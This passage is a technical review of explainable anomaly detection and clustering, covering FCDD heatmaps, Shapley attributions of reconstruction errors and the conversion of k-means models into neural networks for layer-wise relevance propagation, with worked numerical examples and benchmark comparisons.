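Liznerski and colleagues tested FCDD on MVTec-AD, which contains images of 15 kinds of manufactured objects and materials, with maps of their defects. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen defective pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen defect-free one. FCDD reached an average of 0.92, against 0.89 for the best competitors, and 0.96 after training with one labelled example of each defect type. The ability to use known defects is an advantage over a one-class support vector machine. The restriction to convolutions made detection slightly worse on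 the photographs of ImageNet, where FCDD reached an AUC of 0.94, against 0.97 for a similar detector without the restriction.

The heatmaps also revealed faults in the detector. When Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD to treat horses as anomalies, it highlighted bars, fences and a watermark that appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs. This is a Clever Hans effect, a correct output based on an irrelevant feature.

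Bertoldo and Decencière (2022), in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, repeated most of the experiments and matched the figures for every class to within two percentage points. FCDD's lead over other methods varies by class, and on screws it reached 0.86 while one competitor reached 1.00. After a significance test across the classes, they advised caution about the claim that FCDD exceeds the state of the art. They also found that on some classes, such as carpet, the heatmaps were best early in training and then worsened, which a user without labelled defects would not notice.

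FCDD's cell values add up to its score by design, but this does not make the heatmap precise, because the grid does not show which pixels within a receptive field raised a cell's value. The blur assumes that the central ones did. When Liznerski and colleagues enlarged the field from 53 to 243 pixels, the AUC for locating defects fell from 0.88 to 0.75. FCDD also requires a new detector, while neuralization explains the one already in use. Liznerski and colleagues compared FCDD with gradients and reconstruction errors, but not with the one-class decomposition.

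### Shapley values for reconstruction errors

Many anomaly detectors compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with a linear projection, and an autoencoder does it with a neural network. Inputs unlike the training data have large reconstruction errors, so the squared error serves as the anomaly score. This score is a sum of one squared error per feature, so it looks like a ready-made attribution.

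*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) questions this reading. Suppose three sensors normally agree, and one of them suddenly shows 3 while the others show 0. A one-component PCA reconstructs all three as 1, their mean, and the squared errors are 4, 1 and 1. A third of the score falls on sensors that work perfectly. The paper computes Shapley values of the total error instead, and uses a probabilistic version of PCA to calculate exactly what the error would be if some features were unknown. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) takes the features with the largest errors and asks which inputs led to each bad reconstruction. (SHAP is a widely used family of methods for computing Shapley values.)

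The one-class decomposition has the same weakness. If the support vectors lie densely along the line where the three sensors agree, the nearest one to $(3,0,0)$ is $(1,1,1)$, and the squared differences are again 4, 1 and 1. Sharing the outlier score according to distance is faithful to the detector, but it does not identify the broken sensor any more clearly.

*Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) proves that for independent sensors and an optimal classifier, a test based on the full Shapley value makes exactly as many errors as a test based on a single term of its sum. With two strongly correlated sensors, the full-value test can be better or worse, depending on the sign of the correlation. The computationally intensive averaging over subsets therefore does not reliably improve the search for a faulty sensor.

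*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tests seven detectors on 209 trading days, ten of which a regulator had identified as manipulated. An autoencoder flagged all ten days with 41 alerts, and a one-class support vector machine flagged nine with 42. The study explains the autoencoder with exact SHAP values, computed over every subset of the features. These values explain how far the reconstruction error exceeds the average for a background sample, whereas the one-class decomposition explains the score itself, as far as possible.

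### Self-explaining detectors and a test of localisation (2025–2026)

Relevance can also help detect anomalies. *NERO* (2025) uses LRP to compute how much each neuron in the penultimate layer of an image classifier contributes to the output. It then compares this pattern of contributions with the average pattern for each class. A poor match suggests that the image comes from outside the training distribution.

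*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) builds explanations into a detector for tabular data, as FCDD does for images. The detector, WAND, searches for directions in feature space along which an input stands out, and uses their components as the attribution. Across 47 datasets, WAND had the best average rank against 16 other unsupervised detectors, with comparable detection accuracy. Its explanations were more accurate than those of SHAP and of LIME, which fits a simple model around each input. They also needed far fewer evaluations of the detector. This advantage matters less in a comparison with neuralization, which also needs only one backward pass.

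A detector may identify anomalies accurately without showing what caused them. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) used the per-dimension scores of three of the best time-series detectors, based on reconstruction, prediction and clustering respectively, to locate anomalies. All three did hardly better than chance. They were worst on faults that affected between 4 and 12 dimensions on average, and best on faults that affected about 140. Neuralization shows how much each feature contributes to a detector's distance. If most of that distance comes from normal dimensions, a faithful explanation will also point to those dimensions.

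## Rewriting k-means models as neural networks (2019–2022)

An anomaly detector compares an input with the data as a whole, whereas a clustering model compares it with several groups and chooses one. In standard k-means, with $\mu_k$ as the centre, or centroid, of cluster $k$, an input $x$ belongs to cluster $c$ if

$$\|x-\mu_c\|^2 < \|x-\mu_k\|^2 \quad\text{for all } k \neq c$$

A k-means model outputs only a cluster label for each data point. Earlier attempts to interpret clusters mostly trained a decision tree to imitate the model, but Kauffmann and colleagues point out that making such a tree more faithful to the model usually makes it harder to read. Their method, which they published in 2019 and revised in December 2021, converts the k-means model itself into a neural network.

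### Why the logit and not the probability

A label has no size that one could divide among features, so the method first needs a score. Soft k-means supplies a candidate by giving each cluster a probability:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, o_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta\, o_k(x)}}$$

Here $o_k(x) = \|x-\mu_k\|^2$ is the outlierness of the input with respect to cluster $k$. The stiffness $\beta$ sets how strongly the probability concentrates on the nearest cluster.

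This probability flattens out where the assignment is clearest. Suppose there are three clusters with centroids $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,6)$, and $\beta = 0.1$. The input $(-10,-10)$ belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.99993, and moving twice as far out, to $(-20,-20)$, raises the probability only to 0.99999998. The probability also never reaches zero, so it has no root point.

The logit, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, has neither problem. It rises from 9.6 to 17.6 between the two inputs, and it is zero where the probability is one half and negative below that. The logit increases with the probability, so their gradients point in the same direction at any input. Sensitivity analysis would therefore rank the features identically for both. But the choice matters for methods such as LRP, which divide the value of the score among the features.

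Explaining only the closeness to centroid $c$ would leave out the competing clusters. Samek and colleagues show the effect of such an omission with an image classifier. In a photograph of a car and a locomotive, both objects contributed to the raw score for "passenger car", but in the explanation of the logit, the locomotive counted against the class, because evidence for a locomotive makes a passenger car less probable.

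### The logit as a soft minimum

The logit turns out to be a pooling operation. The probability of all the other clusters together, $1-P$, has the same denominator as $P$, so the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{1-P(c\mid x)} = \log\frac{e^{-\beta o_c}}{\sum_{k\neq c} e^{-\beta o_k}} = -\log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{-\beta (o_k - o_c)}$$

By the definition of the soft minimum, the last expression is

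$$\beta \; \underset{k \neq c}{\text{smin}^\beta}\,\{\,o_k(x) - o_c(x)\,\}$$

Each difference measures how much worse the input fits another cluster than its own. The soft minimum depends mainly on the smallest difference, since an input belongs to a cluster only if it fits every other cluster less well. The proof does not use the form of $o_k$, so it holds for any measure of outlierness.

### Two layers for standard k-means

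For standard k-means, each difference is simple to compute. One expands the two squares:

$$\|x-\mu_k\|^2 - \|x-\mu_c\|^2 = \big(\|x\|^2 - 2\mu_k^\top x + \|\mu_k\|^2\big) - \big(\|x\|^2 - 2\mu_c^\top x + \|\mu_c\|^2\big)$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The rest is linear in $x$, so an ordinary neuron can compute it:

$$h_k = w_k^\top x + b_k, \qquad w_k = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k), \qquad b_k = \|\mu_k\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2$$

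These neurons, one per competitor, form the detection layer, and a soft minimum over them forms the second layer. Each neuron measures a direction, from the competitor's centroid towards the centroid of cluster $c$, whereas the neurons in the one-class support vector machine measure a distance.

At the input $(1,1)$, the network for the first of the three clusters computes:

| Competitor | $w_k$ | $b_k$ | $h_k$ |
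|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (−8, 0) | 16 | 8 |
| (0, 6) | (0, −12) | 36 | 24 |

The squared distances confirm this. They are 2 to the first centroid, 10 to the second and 26 to the third, which gives differences of 8 and 24. The pooling layer then yields a logit of

$$-\log\big(e^{-0.8} + e^{-2.4}\big) = -\log(0.449 + 0.091) \approx 0.62$$

and hence a probability of about 0.65. The second cluster accounts for most of the sum because it is the closer competitor.

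A detection neuron is zero on the boundary halfway between two centroids. Elsewhere, its value is the input's distance to that boundary times twice the distance between the centroids. The input $(1,1)$ lies 1 unit from the boundary between the first and second clusters, whose centroids are 4 units apart, so the neuron's value is $2 \times 4 \times 1 = 8$.

Because of this factor, the smallest $h_k$ identifies the competitor with the nearest centroid, which is not always the one with the nearest boundary. If the third centroid were at $(0,20)$, an input at $(0,9)$ would have detection values of 16 and 40. The second cluster would dominate the pool even though its boundary is 2 units away and the third cluster's is 1 unit away. Finding the smallest change that would move the input to another cluster would therefore require a different score.

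### What the rewriting preserves

For soft k-means the network preserves everything, because the logit determines the probability. Its weights come from the centroids by subtraction, without any training.

Standard k-means makes hard assignments and has no $\beta$. In the 2021 revision, Kauffmann and colleagues therefore put a hard minimum first:

$$f_c(x) = \min_{k\neq c} h_k$$

The score $f_c$ is positive exactly when $x$ lies in cluster $c$, because the smallest difference is positive only if all of them are. In the example, $f_c = 8$. The network reproduces every k-means assignment, but k-means never computed the number 8. Dividing each $h_k$ by the distance between the two centroids would produce the same assignments but different scores, and therefore different attributions. The people who built the network therefore partly chose the score being explained for hard k-means.

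The hard and soft versions can also disagree in sign. At $(1.5, 2.67)$ both detection values are about 4. The first centroid is the nearest, so $f_c$ is positive, but the first cluster's probability is 0.43, less than that of its two competitors combined, so its logit is −0.29.

The revision treats these as two separate questions. One is why cluster $c$ is more probable than any other single cluster, which leads to the hard minimum. The other is why its probability exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and for this the score is

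$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} + \log\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

The second term is zero at a threshold of one half. With three clusters and $\theta = \tfrac13$, it adds 0.69, and the score is positive whenever the cluster's probability is above the one third it would have under an even split.

Each network covers only one cluster. A negative output does not identify the correct cluster, so a full replacement for k-means needs as many networks as clusters, as Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) note in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*. They clustered the trading days from 1992 to 2012 into eight market states, using the 45 correlations between ten industrial sectors, computed over windows of 40 trading days, as features. Each of the eight networks therefore has seven detection neurons, each with 45 inputs. Explaining one assignment requires only the network of the assigned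 cluster.

Earlier studies of these market states had used hierarchical k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two. Wand and colleagues switched to standard k-means so that they could neuralize the model. Their states broadly resembled the earlier ones but appeared more often in short, isolated episodes. They suggest that the change of algorithm may be the reason, since neuralization itself left the trained model unchanged.

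### Kernel k-means

Standard k-means separates any two clusters with a flat boundary, so it cannot represent a ring around a central group. Kernel k-means removes this restriction by mapping the data into a feature space and computing centroids there, but an explanation in terms of that space's dimensions would mean little to a user. For the Gaussian kernel, Kauffmann and colleagues therefore represent each cluster by a set $C_k$ of support vectors $u_j$ in the input space. They define $o_k(x)$ as the outlierness of $x$ under a kernel density estimate with one Gaussian centered on each support vector. This outlierness is a soft minimum of the squared distances from $x$ to the support vectors, with stiffness $\gamma$.

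The logit proposition gives a naive network for this model. The first layer measures the distances to all support vectors, the second takes a soft minimum for each cluster, and the third subtracts $o_c$ from every competitor's $o_k$ before the final minimum. This subtraction makes the backward pass difficult. If $o_k$ is 1,010 and $o_c$ is 1,000, the evidence for cluster $c$ is only 10, but the pass would have to send 1,010 units of relevance along one branch and −1,000 along the other. A small error in dividing either amount could be larger than the evidence.

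The improved network subtracts first and pools afterwards. This is possible because one can move a constant inside a soft minimum, and because reversing all the signs turns a soft minimum into a soft maximum. Together these two facts give

$$\text{smin}_j\{a_j\} - \text{smin}_i\{b_i\} = \text{smin}_j\{a_j - \text{smin}_i\{b_i\}\} = \text{smin}_j\{\text{smax}_i\{a_j - b_i\}\}$$

where all the soft operations have the same stiffness and use means instead of sums. If $a_j$ and $b_i$ are squared distances to two support vectors, $\|x\|^2$ cancels in $a_j - b_i$ just as it did for centroids. The network has four layers:

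$$h_{ij} = 2(u_i-u_j)^\top x + \|u_j\|^2 - \|u_i\|^2$$

$$h_j = \underset{i\in C_c}{\text{smax}^\gamma}\{h_{ij}\}, \qquad h_k = \underset{j\in C_k}{\text{smin}^\gamma}\{h_j\}, \qquad f_c = \min_{k\neq c}\{h_k\}$$

Each linear neuron compares one support vector $u_i$ of cluster $c$ with one support vector $u_j$ of a competitor.

For example, cluster $c$ might have the support vectors $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and its only competitor $(4,0)$ and $(4,2)$, with $\gamma = 1$. At the input $(1,0)$ the first two layers give:

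| Competitor's support vector | Against (0, 0) | Against (0, 2) | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 | 4 | 7.33 |
| (4, 2) | 12 | 8 | 11.33 |

The soft minimum of 7.33 and 11.33 is 8.00. The naive network computes the same value by subtracting $o_c = 1.675$ from $o_k = 9.675$.

In the version that Samek and colleagues present, the last minimum is also soft, with its own stiffness $\beta$, and $\beta$ times the output is the logit of a cluster probability. If $\beta = \gamma$ and the densities are normalised, this probability is the one given by Bayes' rule for clusters with equal prior probabilities. A larger $\beta$ makes the cluster assignment sharper. Differences in normalisation between the clusters only change the biases of the first layer.

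The four-layer network reproduces the decision based on $o_k$ exactly, but this decision can differ from that of the original kernel k-means. The original compares squared distances in feature space,

$$\|\Phi(x)-\mu_k\|^2 = 1 - 2e^{-\gamma o_k(x)} + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of the mapped support vectors. The last term is larger for compact clusters than for spread-out ones. The two rules therefore agree everywhere only if all the centroids have the same norm, which Kauffmann and colleagues expect to hold approximately when the clusters are about equally heterogeneous.

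Otherwise the difference can be large. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, one cluster might have a single support vector at 0 on a line, and the other might have support vectors at 10 and 13. An input at −3 is much closer to the first cluster, but its squared distance in feature space is 2.00 to the first centroid and 1.50 to the second, so the original rule assigns it to the second cluster. The rule based on $o_k$ assigns it to the first, which seems more sensible but is a different decision. For an already trained kernel k-means model, one would have to check how often the two rules disagree before trusting the explanations.

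### The number of neurons

Pairing support vectors makes the first layer large. With 20 clusters of 10 support vectors each, the network for one cluster needs $19 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}900$ linear neurons, while the naive version needs 200 distances. With 1,000 support vectors per cluster, the numbers are 19 million and 20,000. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend using about 10 support vectors per cluster.

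"From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks" lists several ways to keep the network small, such as replacing many support vectors with a few representative ones. Its experiments use a model that is small from the outset and describes each cluster as a mixture of a few spherical Gaussians of equal weight and width. Training alternates between assigning each data point to the most likely cluster and moving the Gaussians towards the points assigned to them. The resulting support vectors are weighted averages of data points and need not be data points themselves. This approach does not help a user who already has a large kernel model, since shrinking that model may change its assignments.

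For cases that require many support vectors, they suggest pruning, which evaluates only the neurons that noticeably affect the minima and maxima. A distant support vector has almost no influence on a soft minimum, so pruning should change the result only slightly, by an amount that depends on the stiffness.

A later result suggests that the quadratic growth in computation is avoidable. For support vector classifiers with the same kind of pairwise layer, Bley and colleagues split the nested sums of the explanation into separate sums over the two classes, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of support vectors. This works because each neuron's value is a term for $j$ minus a term for $i$, which makes the share of support vector $i$ in the soft maximum the same for every $j$. The neurons $h_{ij}$ of kernel k-means also have this form.

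### Clustering on top of a deep network

Deep clustering passes the input through a neural network and clusters the resulting activations $a$. If the clustering step is k-means, neuralization adds two layers to the existing network. The first computes $h_k = w_k^\top a + b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ have the same formulas as before but use centroids in activation space. The second takes the minimum. The original layers are unchanged, and LRP already has rules for them.

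Some deep models assign clusters with a softmax over the scores $\mu_k^\top a$. The log-ratio between the probabilities of clusters $c$ and $k$ is then $(\mu_c-\mu_k)^\top a$, so the detection layer needs no bias and no factor of 2. The minimum over all $k \neq c$ is the log-ratio between the probability of cluster $c$ and that of its strongest competitor.

Other models base the probabilities on a t-Student similarity, typically $1/(1+\|a-\mu_k\|^2)$. The log-ratio is then

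$$\log\big(1+\|a-\mu_k\|^2\big) - \log\big(1+\|a-\mu_c\|^2\big)$$

The logarithms prevent the squared terms from cancelling, and Kauffmann and colleagues found no equivalent network of this kind. The most probable cluster is still the one with the nearest centroid, so the two k-means layers reproduce the assignment but not its probability.

The lower layers can limit the method in practice even when the conversion at the top is exact. To explain SCAN, a deep clustering model from 2020, researchers replaced its feature extractor with VGG-16, on which the LRP rules had been extensively tested. The retrained model reached a clustering accuracy of 72.6 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for the original.

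### Gaussian mixtures, DBSCAN and hierarchies

The linear detection layer depends on the cancellation of $\|x\|^2$, and this limits which models one can convert exactly. A Gaussian mixture, for instance, describes each cluster by a mean and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which sets the cluster's width and orientation. If all clusters share one covariance matrix, the quadratic terms cancel and the log-ratio between two clusters is linear. If the matrices differ, the term

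$$\tfrac12\, x^\top\big(\Sigma_k^{-1} - \Sigma_c^{-1}\big)\,x$$

remains. The soft minimum over competitors still holds, but the detection neurons become quadratic, and the propagation rules for linear neurons no longer apply directly.

In 2019 Kauffmann and colleagues left DBSCAN, affinity propagation and hierarchical clustering for later work. DBSCAN joins points into a cluster if a chain of close neighbours in a dense region connects them. Affinity propagation selects some data points as representatives, called exemplars. Hierarchical clustering merges or splits groups step by step. If an affinity propagation model uses squared Euclidean distance and assigns new inputs to the nearest exemplar, the k-means network should apply with exemplars in place of centroids. The network can't be reused this way for DBSCAN or hierarchical clustering.

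The 2021 revision proposes a substitute model for DBSCAN, hierarchical clustering and spectral clustering (which uses a graph of similarities). Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these methods typically rely on distances between individual points, as kernel k-means does. One can therefore keep the four-layer network and adjust its parameters, such as the weights of the support vectors, until its boundaries match the given clusters. The same procedure works for clusters that experts have corrected by hand.

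This conversion requires training, so unlike the others it is not exact. They expect the adjusted network to stay closer to the original model than a general-purpose classifier would, and so to be less likely to add or hide a Clever Hans effect. The argument is plausible, but their experiments cover only standard, kernel and deep k-means. DBSCAN also labels isolated points as noise, while kernel k-means assigns every input to a cluster, so the substitute would need an extra rule for noise.

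No exact network for DBSCAN, hierarchical clustering or general Gaussian mixtures seems to have followed. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) instead explains DBSCAN with counterfactuals, which are slightly altered versions of a point that would end up in a different cluster. It notes that two points can be close in Euclidean distance but effectively far apart for DBSCAN, because only a long chain of dense neighbours connects them. This obstacle would also affect neuralization.

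For hierarchies, Wand and colleagues suggest explaining each split separately. If every split is a k-means model with two clusters, each cluster has only one competitor, so the minimum over competitors is unnecessary and the network reduces to a single linear neuron. Methods that build the hierarchy by merging the closest groups do not in general assign points to the nearest centroid, so this simplification does not apply to them.

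## Tracing a cluster assignment back to the input (2019–2022)

The networks built from k-means compute how much better an input fits its own cluster than the other clusters. To explain an assignment, LRP has to pass this score back through a pooling layer, which compares the clusters, and then a linear detection layer, which takes the features as input. The 2019 version of Kauffmann and colleagues' paper used deep Taylor decomposition to derive rules for both layers. The 2021 revision kept the pooling rule but changed the reference point in the linear layer, and this change can reverse the sign of an explanation.

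### Dividing the score among competitors

In the example with centroids $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,6)$, the input $(1,1)$ belongs to the first cluster, and the detection values for the two competitors are 8 and 24. With $\beta = 0.1$ their soft minimum is 6.16, and the logit is $\beta$ times that, or 0.62.

The root-point argument for the one-class support vector machine carries over, with competitors in place of support vectors. Lowering both detection values by 6.16, to 1.84 and 17.84, brings the soft minimum to zero, and each competitor receives the score times the slope of the soft minimum at its own value:

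$$R_k = \frac{e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_{k'\neq c} e^{-\beta h_{k'}}}\, f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the score at the output. The shares are 0.83 for the second cluster and 0.17 for the third. Most of the relevance goes to the nearest competitor, and a very distant cluster would receive almost none.

In the 2021 revision, Kauffmann and colleagues apply the same shares to the hard minimum. The score is then 8, of which the second cluster receives 6.66 and the third 1.34. This split no longer follows from a Taylor expansion, because a hard minimum has slope 1 for the smallest value and 0 for the rest. The soft shares are a design choice that keeps the explanation continuous.

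The split also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ each competitor receives 4, and at a very large $\beta$ the second cluster receives all 8. The revision proposes setting $\beta$ to one divided by the average score over the dataset. If that average were 8, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12.

The revision also proves that the equal split at $\beta = 0$ is the Shapley value of the minimum if an absent detection value counts as zero. When all the detection values are positive, setting any of them to zero makes the minimum zero, so only the complete set has a nonzero value, which its members share equally. The corresponding reference point is an input equally far from all centroids, which is $(2,3)$ in the example. Four centroids in a plane usually have no such point. The result gives the rule limited support because the heuristic never sets $\beta$ to zero.

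### The origin or the midpoint

The detection neuron for the second cluster computes $-8x_1 + 16$, which is 8 at the input. To distribute the neuron's relevance of 6.66 to the features, the simplest rule in the 2019 version treats the bias as an additional input with the constant value 1 and places the reference point at the origin. The contributions are then $-8$ from feature 1 and $+16$ from the bias, so feature 1 receives $-6.66$ and the bias $13.31$. The third cluster's neuron passes $-0.67$ to feature 2 and another 2.02 to the bias.

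Both features thus appear to count against the assignment, although on each the input is closer to its own centroid than to the relevant competitor's. This happens because the origin is the centroid of the first cluster, where the score is 16. The explanation therefore describes why the score at $(1,1)$ is lower than 16, but a user wants to know why the input belongs to the cluster at all.

The origin also depends on the units. If feature 1 were a temperature in degrees Celsius, converting it to kelvins would add 273.15 to every value, which would leave every k-means assignment unchanged but change the feature's relevance from $-6.66$ to about $-1{,}825$. The 2019 version suggested alternatives with nearer roots, such as the positive-weight rule for activations and a rule for pixels that uses their lowest and highest possible values.

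The revision instead uses the midpoint between the two centroids, $m_k = (\mu_c + \mu_k)/2$:

$$R_i = \sum_{k\neq c} \frac{(x_i - m_{ik})\,w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} - m_{i'k})\,w_{i'k}}\, R_k$$

The midpoint between the first two centroids is $(2,0)$. The input differs from it by $(-1, 1)$, and multiplying this difference elementwise by the weights $(-8, 0)$ gives contributions of 8 from feature 1 and 0 from feature 2, so feature 1 receives the full 6.66. The midpoint for the third cluster is $(0,3)$, and feature 2 receives the full 1.34.

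| Reference point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | −6.66 | −0.67 | 15.33 |
| Midpoints | 6.66 | 1.34 | 0 |

The detection neuron is zero at the midpoint, so the bias cancels. The feature attributions add up to the whole score, and shifting all the data leaves the explanation unchanged.

The numerator of the midpoint rule also has a simple form:

$$(x_i - m_{ik})\,w_{ik} = (x_i - \mu_{ik})^2 - (x_i - \mu_{ic})^2$$

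A feature supports the assignment if its value is closer to the assigned centroid's value than to the competing centroid's, and opposes it otherwise. For centroids at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$, the input $(-1,3)$ belongs to the first cluster with a score of 16. The rule gives feature 1 a relevance of 24 and feature 2 a relevance of $-8$, because 3 is closer to 4 than to 0. Using the nearest root on the boundary would have given each feature a relevance of 8, hiding the fact that feature 2 opposes the assignment.

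With only two clusters, neuralization-propagation (NEON) amounts to subtracting squared distances feature by feature, which requires no network. The result equals the Shapley value with the midpoint between the two cluster centers as reference. The network is useful only when the explanation has to weight several competing clusters.

These weights are a source of error. The linear rule treats each competitor's share as constant, but the second cluster's share rises from 0.83 at the input to 0.97 at the midpoint $(2,0)$. The 2019 version proves that the approximation improves as $\beta$ grows. If the smallest of $m$ detection values is below all the others by at least $\Delta$, its share is at least $1/(1+(m-1)e^{-\beta\Delta})$. But the 2021 heuristic sets $\beta$ times a typical score to 1, far from the range in which this bound is tight.

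In kernel k-means, the relevance passes through two more pooling layers before it reaches pairs of support vectors. A pair can receive relevance even if its detection value is close to zero, and the midpoint rule would then divide by a number close to zero. The revision avoids this by first multiplying the pair's relevance by $h_{ij}/h_k$, the pair's detection value relative to the pooled value for that competitor. With this rescaling, relevance is only approximately conserved.

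In deep clustering, LRP continues from the centroids down through the original network. For VGG-16, Kauffmann and colleagues calculate each contribution as $a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$. This rule is between the basic rule and the positive-weight rule. They set $\gamma$ to between 0.1 and 0.25, so negative weights still affect the result.

### Digits and their competitors

The 2019 version tested the rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Kauffmann and colleagues fixed the ten clusters to the ten digit classes instead of using the models to discover clusters, so that they knew what the models were supposed to represent.

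The standard k-means model used the average image of each class as its centroid. The kernel model had ten support vectors per class, and the deep model was a three-layer network trained to gather each class around a fixed centroid. Standard k-means assigned 63 per cent of the images to the right digit, and the other two models more than 90 per cent. Its heatmaps also aligned less well with the digits. For a 3, the explanations highlighted two empty areas on the left, which matter because filling them in would turn the 3 into an 8.

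Since each competitor has its own neuron, one can also trace the relevance through one competitor at a time. For a 0, the relevance that came through the cluster of 1s formed a vertical bar, and the relevance that came through the cluster of 3s formed a stroke at the top. For a 3, the main competitor was 5, and the top of the digit distinguished the two. This breakdown is a clear benefit of the network structure, though the evidence for it is limited to a few digits. A method that uses only the final score would need further work to produce it.

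### Two benchmarks

Kauffmann and colleagues used pixel-flipping to measure the accuracy of the explanations. For each image, they searched for the nearest point $\tilde{x}$ at which the evidence for the cluster fell to zero, then replaced pixels with their values at $\tilde{x}$, starting with the most relevant. They ranked the pixels of all images together, which also tests whether an explanation assigns more relevance to images with stronger evidence.

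NEON did better than sensitivity analysis and Gradient × Input but worse than two other baselines, Integrated Gradients from $\tilde{x}$ and a method that divided the score in proportion to the squared differences $(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2$. Kauffmann and colleagues objected that these two had an unfair advantage because they used the same reference point as the test. The objection is sound, because both methods give zero relevance to any pixel that already equals its value at $\tilde{x}$, and flipping such a pixel cannot change the score. Still, this experiment does not show that NEON would do better than them in a neutral comparison. Its demonstrated advantage was speed, since the other two methods first have to find $\tilde{x}$ for every image.

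The revision introduced a test without this problem. It starts with no features and adds them from most to least relevant. Random draws from a kernel density estimate, conditional on the features already present, fill in the missing ones. After each step the test checks whether the model assigns the result to the original cluster. The area under this curve runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. (For the deep models, missing activations are simply zero.)

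Kauffmann and colleagues compared NEON with up to seven baselines on 16 combinations of model and data, and it had the highest score on 14. A selection shows how much the margin varied:

| Model and data | Clusters | Random order | Squared features | Integrated Gradients | NEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, wine | 6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| K-means, census | 7 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
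| Kernel k-means, sales | 6 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Kernel k-means, newsgroups | 20 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| SCAN, STL-10 photographs | 10 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| SCAN, STL-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 6.8 | 23.4 |

The "squared features" baseline ignores the clustering model and ranks features by the square of their value. On the standardised tabular data, this measures how far each value lies from the average. The baseline nearly matched NEON on the census data and slightly beat it on the sales data, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model. NEON's larger margins on text and on images with 10 clusters are more convincing.

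A baseline for standard k-means gives a more precise measure of what the network contributes. It subtracts the squared distances feature by feature but considers only the nearest competing cluster. NEON scored 2.6 points higher on average over the five k-means datasets. On the wine data, the two methods scored the same with two clusters, as they must algebraically, and NEON outperformed the baseline with more clusters.

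With 1,000 SCAN clusters, NEON was hardly better than a random order. A larger $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers made it rank first again, but the researchers discovered this using the same test. Changing $\beta$ mostly had little effect, and the heuristic came close to the best value.

### Newsgroups with low agreement scores

Users of clustering usually judge the quality of their clusters by comparing them with known labels. Kauffmann and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages posted to 20 discussion groups around 1996, to argue that this comparison can underestimate the clusters' quality.

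They represented each message by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. They then ran kernel k-means, starting from the true groups. The clusters in the 2019 version had a poor purity of 45 per cent, meaning that only 45 per cent of messages carried the most common label in their cluster.

Explanations in terms of word-vector dimensions would be unreadable, but LRP can assign relevance to each word instead. Averaging the word vectors and applying the first layer of the cluster network are both linear operations, so one can merge them into a single layer that takes each word separately. For two messages that came from different newsgroups but fell in the same cluster, the explanation highlighted "evidence" in both, along with words such as "court", "warrant" and "illegal". For another pair, one about motorcycle specifications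 and one offering a car rack for bikes, the relevant words included "bike", "car" and "seat".

The 2021 revision used a different model and the adjusted Rand index, which measures the agreement between two groupings, corrected for chance. The clusters scored 32 per cent. The same type of model scored only 45 per cent when its assignments during training were fixed to the true labels, so much of the disagreement came from the word vectors or the model, not from the search for clusters. Among the new examples, a message about Mercury's orbit and one about morality from an atheism group shared a cluster because both mentioned physics.

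Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the explanations support the clusters despite the low scores. The explanations do show that a cluster can disagree with the labels without being wrong, since a message about morality can contain a good deal of physics. But the researchers chose the four messages in each version, and any model built on averaged word vectors will tend to group messages with related vocabulary and then highlight those words. A stronger test would show readers the explanations for a random sample of assignments and ask which assignments they accept. The morality example could even support the opposite conclusion, because the message used atoms only as an analogy and a user sorting messages by topic might consider the assignment wrong.

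### Clusters inside an image classifier

Clustering can also be used to study a neural network's internal representations, which contain too many neurons to inspect one by one. Kauffmann and colleagues passed an image through VGG-16 and treated each position on a layer's grid of activations as a data point. They grouped these points into eight clusters and traced each cluster back to the pixels, which summarized the layer in eight heatmaps.

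For a drawing of a spiral, the clusters in the third block of layers corresponded to edges with particular orientations, and those in the fourth block to different curvatures. For a painting of dogs playing poker, the third block had clusters for the green background and for fur, while clusters in the fifth covered the dogs, a lamp and a picture on the wall. The 2019 version also included a street scene, in which one cluster in the last block represented a streetcar and another a tiny street light.

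The progression from edges to objects matches what other studies have found in such networks. However, the researchers named the clusters by looking at the heatmaps, and they ran k-means separately on each image, so a "dog" cluster in one image has no counterpart in another.

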